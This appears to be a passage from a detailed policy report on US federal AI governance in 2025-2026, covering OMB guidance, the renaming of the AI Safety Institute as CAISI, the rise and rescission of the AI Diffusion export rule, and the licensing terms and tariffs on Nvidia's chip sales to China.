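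OMB could rewrite the guidance that Biden's order had shaped, but it could not drop guidance altogether. According to a footnote in M-25-21, the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Congress passed during Trump's first term, required OMB to issue the memorandum. OMB also linked both memoranda to the Advancing American AI Act, another statute on the government's own use of AI.

Administration officials presented the change as a break with earlier practice. In the White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". A White House fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, said the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction"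 from the previous administration's.

The think tank Brookings compared the old and new texts in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) and found more continuity than change. OMB kept:

- the Chief AI Officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024;
- the council that brings these officers together under OMB;
- the public inventories of how agencies use AI;
- the requirement to test risky systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and allow people to intervene.

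OMB merged the two protected categories, for rights and for safety, into one called "high-impact AI". It dropped election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent from its examples, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. Some provisions became stricter. Agencies that exempted a system from the safeguards had to disclose the exemption publicly, and vendors could not train their commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. The purchasing memorandum also urged agencies to buy American AI as far as possible.

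On this evidence, Brookings's account is more accurate than the White House's. The tone changed much more than the requirements did, and the Republican drafters had precedents from their own party. One person quoted by IAPP had already noted that Biden's order broadly resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI.

But this continuity did little to control frontier models. M-25-21 applied only to agencies' own use of AI, excluded national security systems, and created no duties for the public. It would affect developers mainly as suppliers to agencies, and Brookings pointed out that binding contractors typically requires clauses in the purchasing regulations or agency rules. The guidance survived partly because, unlike the reporting duty that ended, it placed its burdens on agencies rather than companies.

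### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Commerce set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST under powers it had long held, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explained, although many people assumed that the order had created the institute, which was announced a day later. The revocation therefore left the institute in place but removed one of the main reasons for having it. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir were among more than 45 organisations that had backed a bill in the previous Congress to authorise it by statute.

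On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute could not compel developers to do anything.

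CAISI stayed within NIST. Its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also had to assess AI systems from rival countries, including for backdoors, and to represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation the department considered burdensome.

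MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a piece for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, and credited support from both parties for this. But Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, thought its purpose had shifted from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable to speed and global competition.

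Both readings fit the announcement. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which matter most for frontier models, continued, but the narrower focus and the new task of opposing foreign regulation support Carvao's point about priorities. Neither the old institute nor the new one could require model testing, and CAISI's later agreements with developers were also voluntary.

CAISI also remained easy to change. The commerce secretary had renamed the institute by press release and could probably close it the same way. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have required Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, so that abolishing it would take another statute.

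### The two January orders that Trump left in place

Biden signed two more orders touching on AI in his last week in office, and Trump revoked neither on his first day. Trump did revoke several other orders that day that Biden had signed in January 2025, so the two orders were not spared because they were recent.

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January to speed up the building of data centres. The Departments of Defense and Energy each had to identify at least three federal sites, if possible, by 28 February 2025. Private companies would lease the land and build data centres that could train frontier models, to operate by the end of 2027. In return, the developers had to match their electricity use with new clean power, pay their own infrastructure costs and meet high labour standards. Biden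 also wanted better security at AI laboratories and further work on the risks of future models.

Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump might have spared the order because he wanted the AI industry to grow. On 23 July 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it, Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14318, according to notes to the U.S. Code reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. The White House lists the new order as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Consistent with Frazier's explanation, Trump kept the aim of building quickly, including on federal land, but ended Biden's conditions on clean power and labour.

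Executive Order 14144, signed on 16 January, dealt with the cybersecurity of the government and its suppliers. According to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), the order's section on AI called for faster use of AI in cyber defence and research into designing secure AI systems. Trump had less reason to object to this section, because it mostly assigned tasks to agencies and placed no requirements on AI developers concerning their models. He amended the order on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, which removed some of Biden's cybersecurity requirements and narrowed the section on AI but left the rest in force.

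## January 2025 to November 2026: the AI Diffusion Rule from issue to formal rescission

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious control on AI hardware, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Federal Register published on 15 January 2025. This interim final rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It also placed the first export control on the weights of closed AI models, whose developers do not publish their weights. The rule took effect on 13 January, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply and accepted comments until the same day. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that deadline and removed most of its text 555 days later.

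### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

Since October 2022 BIS had required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, wherever they took delivery. Group D:5 lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS imposed the controls because it believed that even a small number of chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of such countries.

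The 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to all other countries. BIS reasoned that more capable AI models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. Training such models takes thousands of advanced chips running together for months, so a government can limit where they are trained by limiting where companies build large clusters. BIS wanted to scrutinise sales to friendly countries too, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. It considered model weights even harder to protect, because a thief can copy them, send them anywhere instantly, and then more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

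BIS accepted that overly broad controls could do harm. Foreign companies could not benefit fully from AI without large numbers of chips, and American developers might need to build clusters abroad. ECRA also treats American technological leadership as part of national security. BIS therefore combined the worldwide licence requirement with exceptions that depended on the destination, the quantity and the buyer's security.

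### Country tiers and chip quotas

The rule sorted the world into three groups, usually called tiers:

| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies headquartered and located in the group, if they certified how they would use the chips |
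| All other countries, such as Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, and denial beyond it |
| Macau and Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

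1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

The answer is the same for 8-bit numbers, 2,000 × 8, so TPP avoids the ambiguity over number formats in Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre, to keep manufacturers from avoiding the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

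Dividing the rule's main limits by 16,000 gives their size in H100s:

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National quota for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,000 |
| National quota with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
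| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 317,000 |

The exception for small purchases applied only to direct sales, because BIS wanted to know who would own the chips. A second exception let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models with them. This protected supply chains that run through several countries. Buyers in partner countries used a third exception, which required them to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule's control on weights.

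Large data-centre operators could also seek approval as validated end users, which spared them from applying for a licence each time. A company headquartered in a partner country could obtain one approval to build almost anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5. It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the partner group and no more than 7% in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

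Operators from other countries could apply for a national approval, with a separate allowance in each country that grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS set these allowances to keep each operator about 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Chips within these allowances did not count towards the national quota, so a country could host far more than 49,000 H100s if its operators qualified. The requirements were demanding and, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, included FedRAMP High, a strict American government standard for cloud security, and checks on staff, ownership and suppliers.

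### The control on model weights

As Biden's order on AI had done, BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It added an entry to its list of controlled items, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least that much compute. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial unless the destination was a partner country. But a company headquartered in a partner country could use an exception to keep weights at its own sites elsewhere, outside Macau and Group D:5, if it met security conditions. So an American developer could have run its model from its own data centre in Brazil.

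The control did not cover published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, up to a limit that was never below 2 × 10^25 operations. BIS also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be no need to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would have judged which open model was best.

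BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad in facilities equipped with chips under American jurisdiction. It also warned American cloud providers, which, according to GAO, had to treat certain training runs as a sign of possible diversion and check whether exporting the resulting weights would need a licence. BIS placed no new limits on using a model through an application or a programming interface. It wanted foreign customers to have access to the most capable models while the weights stayed in secure places.

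### The objections

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as the administration released it. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret without proper legislative review, and argued that the controls would cover technology already common in gaming computers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list. The European Commission objected to the restrictions on sales to the others and called the Union an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

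The allies' complaint was harder to answer. The quotas were less severe than they looked because approved operators could exceed them. But Portugal faced a limit that Spain did not, although both belong to NATO and the EU single market. BIS had said that partners needed measures against diversion and an industry likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not explain why each of the other countries failed to meet these criteria.

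The trade figures supported BIS's concern about diversion, though mainly in Southeast Asia. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips in the years after BIS tightened controls on China, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. A narrower rule could have targeted those countries without ranking every country in the world.

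Under Trump, BIS adopted both the commercial and the diplomatic objections. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks.

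### How BIS dropped the rule in May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future". The compliance deadline was 15 May, though *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, wrongly gives that as the date the rule would take effect.

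The press release's "initiated" was more accurate than its other wording, "announced". A year later, GAO was still not aware that Commerce had taken any of the remaining steps towards a rescission. Yet the release described the rule in the past tense, as if BIS had already removed it. Both versions included an instruction to enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, so the difference in wording did not affect what a company could safely ship that week.

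BIS issued three guidance documents with the release, all aimed at China. The first warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific models in Huawei's Ascend series, risked violating American export controls. The second told suppliers that they might need a licence if American chips were used to train models for Chinese companies and they knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The third described warning signs of diversion.

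Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have examined large sales before they happened. Kharon pointed out that the guidance left more of that work to exporters, who had to look for hidden Chinese ownership and verify what buyers told them.

### What exporters faced for 555 days

In April 2026 the regulations still contained the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, and both were legally in force. Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". Ignoring the unenforced parts carried little risk while the same administration held office. But the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for export violations, so a later administration could in theory have pursued shipments made in 2025. Companies would have had a strong objection that they had relied on the government's own announcement.

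A more immediate problem arose because BIS had used the Diffusion Rule to rewrite an older licence requirement. Since November 2023, companies had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to businesses headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, even if the buyer was a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS then promised not to enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older one still applied.

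BIS took more than a year to reply. On 31 May 2026 it issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the 2023 duty still applied. BIS would enforce the same paragraph of the regulations only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) said the guidance closed an ambiguity the rollback had created. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using chips they already had.

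The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had several chances to correct the text earlier. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it planned to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In January 2026, BIS amended the same part of the regulations to relax its policy on Nvidia's H200 but left the worldwide requirement in place. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. This appears to be the draft on worldwide chip permits that Bloomberg reported as withdrawn the same day.

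The delay was probably because officials could not agree on a replacement. BIS could have deleted the old rule on its own at any time, but it would first have had to move the 2023 duty that the rule now contained elsewhere.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

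BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers, and the exceptions for partner countries and small purchases. It also deleted ECCN 4E091 and the provision extending it to models trained abroad. The old rule "has never been enforced", according to the new rule's text as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

BIS went beyond undoing the Diffusion Rule in one respect. Holland & Knight lists among the deletions the approval programme for data-centre operators, which BIS had created in October 2024, three months before the Diffusion Rule divided it in two.

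BIS kept two parts of the old rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the exception for companies that develop, produce or store chips. The other is the January 2025 extension of the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology. The extension widened this claim from chips bound for certain countries to chips bound for anywhere. It matters because foreign factories make most advanced AI chips. BIS can therefore still regulate a chip that travels from Taiwan to a data centre in Norway without passing through the United States, although it no longer requires a licence for most such sales.

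**Data centres with Chinese customers.** Under the main new control, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. In H100s the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750.

This is small by the standards of AI training. At 35% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers companies that rent computing power to run AI models or train smaller ones, as well as those trying to train frontier models.

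BIS closed several ways around the threshold:

- Operators must add together the capacity of linked data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole.
- The control covers access through intermediaries, including a customer that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.
- Chips already installed abroad need a new authorisation if their owner later starts to provide such access.
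- The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

Suppliers cannot avoid the duty by asking no questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects a supplier to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. According to the National Law Review, if the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

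BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. Operators already serving customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS restored the licence requirement that had applied before 2025 to countries on its lists of security, missile-proliferation and arms-embargo concerns. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, it said, they presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries, but sellers must report the shipments, monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce also said that it would watch for other countries that tolerate evasion and might respond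 with import restrictions.

Holland & Knight also reports a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Other firms do not count the Emirates among the added countries. The firms may be describing the same rule differently, since the Emirates are on the missile-proliferation list and buyers there needed licences before the Diffusion Rule. If so, the main change is the exception, which favours a small set of approved companies much as the old programme for data-centre operators would have done.

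BIS also tightened its checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for outside designers. These factories must presume that certain chips are powerful enough to need a licence, and BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers from some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot become authorised, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers without approval.

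### Did the older rules already cover remote access?

BIS presented the data-centre control as new but also claimed that the old rules had covered much of the same conduct. It relies on a 2023 rule that required a licence to send chips to a third country if they were "for" an entity headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS now reads "for" to include chips that a data centre in Malaysia uses to sell computing power to a company in China. On this reading, some operators and their suppliers had been breaking the law since 2023, and BIS could penalise them.

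The evidence is mostly against BIS. The National Law Review pointed out that the 2023 rule did not mention computing sold as a service. WilmerHale quotes earlier official advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, which suggests BIS doubted that it already had the power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

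BIS's own rules also make it harder to read the 2023 duty as covering all rental to Chinese companies. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS made buyers in partner countries promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. That promise would have been largely redundant for Chinese companies if the duty had already covered them. The May 2025 guidance warned only about models for weapons or military intelligence, and in the 2026 rule BIS describes "this new control" as a "logical extension of existing controls".

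BIS has a better case against, for example, a supplier that sold chips to a Malaysian company knowing that the company was buying them solely for one Chinese customer. That supplier could hardly claim that the chips were not "for" the Chinese customer. A general cloud provider with many clients, some of them Chinese, had much less warning. Under the new rule, the practical threat to existing operators is losing future chip supplies if they do not apply for a licence in time. BIS has left open whether it will also seek penalties for past conduct.

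### A second diffusion rule?

Someone who calls the November rule a second diffusion rule can point to its worldwide data-centre control, to the limits in TPP and to the return of licences for Southeast Asia. BIS also kept the headquarters test, under which a company's treatment depends on where its parent is based as well as where its chips are. But most of the machinery that gave the first rule its name did not return:

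| Feature | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips | Every country, with exceptions | Listed countries, plus data centres anywhere that serve restricted companies |
| Limit on a country's total | 790,000,000 TPP in the middle tier | None |
| Preference for allies | Exceptions for companies from 18 partners | No partner list |
| American companies' own data centres abroad | At most 50% of computing power outside the US for approved operators | Exemption in the five added countries, with reports |
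| Renting computing power to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly at the scale of frontier training | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Weights of closed models | Licence at 10^26 operations or more | No specific control |

In 2025 BIS tried to set how much AI computing power each country could have, including countries with no record of helping China. In 2026 it focused mainly on who would use the chips. Poland and Switzerland gained most from the change, because their quotas were removed and they were not put on the list of risky destinations. Malaysia's quota, which it could have exceeded through approved operators, was replaced by a licence requirement with no published ceiling.

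American cloud companies also benefited. The first rule would have stopped an approved American operator from placing more than 7% of its computing power in Malaysia. The second lets it build there without a licence or a fixed cap on that share, as long as its suppliers file their reports and it does not rent too much capacity to Chinese customers.

The November rule is stricter than the 2025 rule on Chinese companies' use of rented computing, provided that BIS enforces it, but the 2025 rule would have done more to protect the models themselves. BIS had justified the control on weights by the danger that a single theft could give a hostile group permanent use of a frontier model, and the November rule did not replace that control. A developer can now send closed weights to a data centre in most countries without obtaining the licence or meeting the security conditions that the 2025 rule would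 have required.

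## April 2025 to late 2026: the changing licences for Nvidia's chip sales to China

The AI Diffusion Rule concerned sales to the whole world. Older controls covered sales to China, and the Trump administration changed its treatment of Nvidia's chips there five times in ten months:

| Date | Decision | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 | Letter to the company |
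| 14 July 2025 | The government will grant H20 licences | Assurance to the company, which Nvidia made public |
| 11 August 2025 | The government will take 15% of H20 revenue from China | Announcement by the president, with no published regulation |
| 8 December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 in return for a 25% payment | Social media post by the president |
| 14 and 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, and a 25% import tariff | Presidential proclamation and BIS final rule |

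### The controls that produced the H20

BIS first restricted AI chips for China as a class on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it had both a computing power of at least 4,800 on the scale BIS now calls TPP and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the computing power of its A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so they fell outside the control. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

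BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The lowest thresholds for control became a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just beneath both. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of about 814 square millimetres:

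TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 had about a seventh of an H100's computing power, but its memory was faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. US export rules did not limit memory speed. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for running models than for training them.

### April 2025: the H20 licence requirement

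On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The published export limits did not change, and the H20 still fell below them. Investors learned of the requirement on 15 April from Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator.

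Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. The charge came to $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, had been about $17 billion in its previous financial year.

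Nvidia's losses were this large partly because it had tailored its chip to one country's rules. Such a chip had few other buyers, and BIS could block its sale by letter without notice.

### July and August 2025: the reversal and the 15% share

On 14 July 2025, 96 days after the requirement began, Nvidia said it was applying for H20 licences and that the government had promised to grant them. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* calls this a quiet reversal. The licence requirement stayed in place, and officials had changed only how they meant to use their discretion.

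Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the next day that the H20 was Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Officials also linked the decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Neither explanation addressed the supercomputer risk that the government had cited in April, and the chip had not changed since. BIS did not have to justify the reversal in court, as an agency subject to the Administrative Procedure Act might have.

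The licences did not come until August. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. He said he had first asked for 20%. The White House said Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

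Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, and the government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. It sold only about $50 million, 15% of which is $7.5 million.

The Chinese government was largely responsible for the shortfall. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia had already lost most of its Chinese H20 sales in April because of a letter from the US government, and by the autumn it had lost them again, even though it now had US licences.

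### The legal objections to charging for a licence

One of the critics' two legal arguments against the 15% share was that ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). A defender could answer that Congress meant to bar only administrative charges, and that a share of later sales is a condition of the licence, not a fee for considering the application. That reading would leave the ban with little purpose, since an agency forbidden to charge for handling an application could still demand a much larger sum for approving it.

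The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from any state. The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value and did not fairly match the exporter's use of the harbour. A payment of 15% of revenue has the same defect.

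The government's first reply was that Nvidia agreed to the payment, although its agreement counts for less because the alternative was to lose the market. Its second, stronger reply was that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China is arguably not exported from any American state.

No court considered either argument. The companies that paid would have been the natural plaintiffs, and they wanted the licences more than the money.

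The arrangement was also hard to reconcile with the purpose of export controls. Congress declared in ECRA that the government should use them only as far as necessary for national security and foreign policy. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger that Chinese purchases of the H20 pose to the United States, and if they pose none, the case for requiring a licence is weak.

### December 2025: the H200 announcement

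On 8 December 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had told President Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. He said the conditions would protect national security, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that shutting American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

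Allowing H200 sales was a larger concession than allowing H20 sales. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's and far above the October 2023 limits. Huang had valued the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. But the post had no legal force, and the written policy for the H200 remained a presumption of denial for another 38 days.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

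BIS changed the written policy in a final rule (91 Fed. Reg. 1684). Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, defended the change, arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen American technology companies.

Case-by-case review is available for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The H200 qualifies easily, and the limits would also allow a chip a third more powerful than it.

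The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese internet company could therefore seek H200s for a data centre in Shanghai on better terms than for one in Malaysia. BIS did not explain the difference, but it fits the bureau's worries about diversion through third countries.

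To qualify, an applicant must certify or show that:

- the exports will not delay any American customer's order for the applicant's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
- total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no such user will have remote access to them;
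- the buyer checks its customers and protects the site, and the applicant has given BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries;
- cloud customers will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the application does not name, unless BIS agrees;
- an independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

An applicant who neither provides these certifications nor commits to providing them before export faces the old presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements. It can check American sales figures and factory orders fairly easily, but it is much harder to check who uses a computer in a Chinese data centre or where a copied file of weights has gone. The conditions that matter most for security therefore depend largely on what Chinese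 buyers tell Nvidia.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Case-by-case review is then suspended for the exporters that use it until they find another.

The testing requirement matters mainly because it brings chips from Taiwan into the United States before they go to China, which allows the government to charge an import duty. American companies had been buying the H200 since 2024, so its performance was hardly in doubt.

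Trump had imposed that duty the day before, in a proclamation under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The 25% tariff applies to chips in narrow performance ranges that include the H200 and the MI325X. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research and other domestic uses, so the tariff falls largely on chips passing through the United States. The BIS rule does not mention a tariff.

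### The cap and the payment in round numbers

Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers since the chip went on sale. The cap allows

1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000

If 400,000 H200s have already gone to China, the next licence can cover at most 100,000 more. Another 100,000 sales in the United States would raise that allowance by 50,000.

The cap is half of all American sales since the chip's launch, so Nvidia had a large allowance on the first day. The allowance grows slowly after that because American customers have moved on to newer chips. The formula also discourages Nvidia from making another chip only for China, like the H20, because its allowance would be zero.

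BIS described the cap in units in its preamble but in aggregate TPP in the regulation itself. The two methods give the same result for a single model, because every H200 has the same TPP, but would give different results if BIS pooled several models. If American customers had bought 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 4,000, a cap in units would allow 100,000 of the stronger chip to go to China, while a cap in TPP would allow 62,500. The regulation refers to "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests that BIS will count each model separately.

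The tariff also differs from the "25%" in Trump's announcement, because it applies to a chip's declared value on import and not to Nvidia's revenue from the Chinese buyer. Suppose that Nvidia declares each H200 at $20,000 and sells it for $25,000:

| | Per chip | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff on the import value | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 25% share of the sale price | $6,250 | $3.125 billion |

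The tariff in this example is 20% of the sale price. It is due when the chip enters the United States, before anyone knows whether China will let the chip in.

### How far the tariff answers the objections

The tariff avoids ECRA's ban on fees fairly well. The importer pays it to customs under a trade statute, and BIS neither collects the money nor makes payment a condition in its rule. The Supreme Court has also read section 232 broadly, and in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) it upheld fees that a president had imposed on imported oil under it.

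The constitutional objection is harder to answer, and the tariff route strengthens it in one way. An H20 shipped straight from Taiwan to China may never have been an export from a state, but an H200 that lands in the United States for testing certainly is one when it leaves. The government argues that the duty applies to the import. But in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886) the Supreme Court understood the constitutional ban on export duties to cover duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". An importer that pays the duty on chips bound for China, but not on identical chips bound for Texas, could argue that its duty fits that description exactly.

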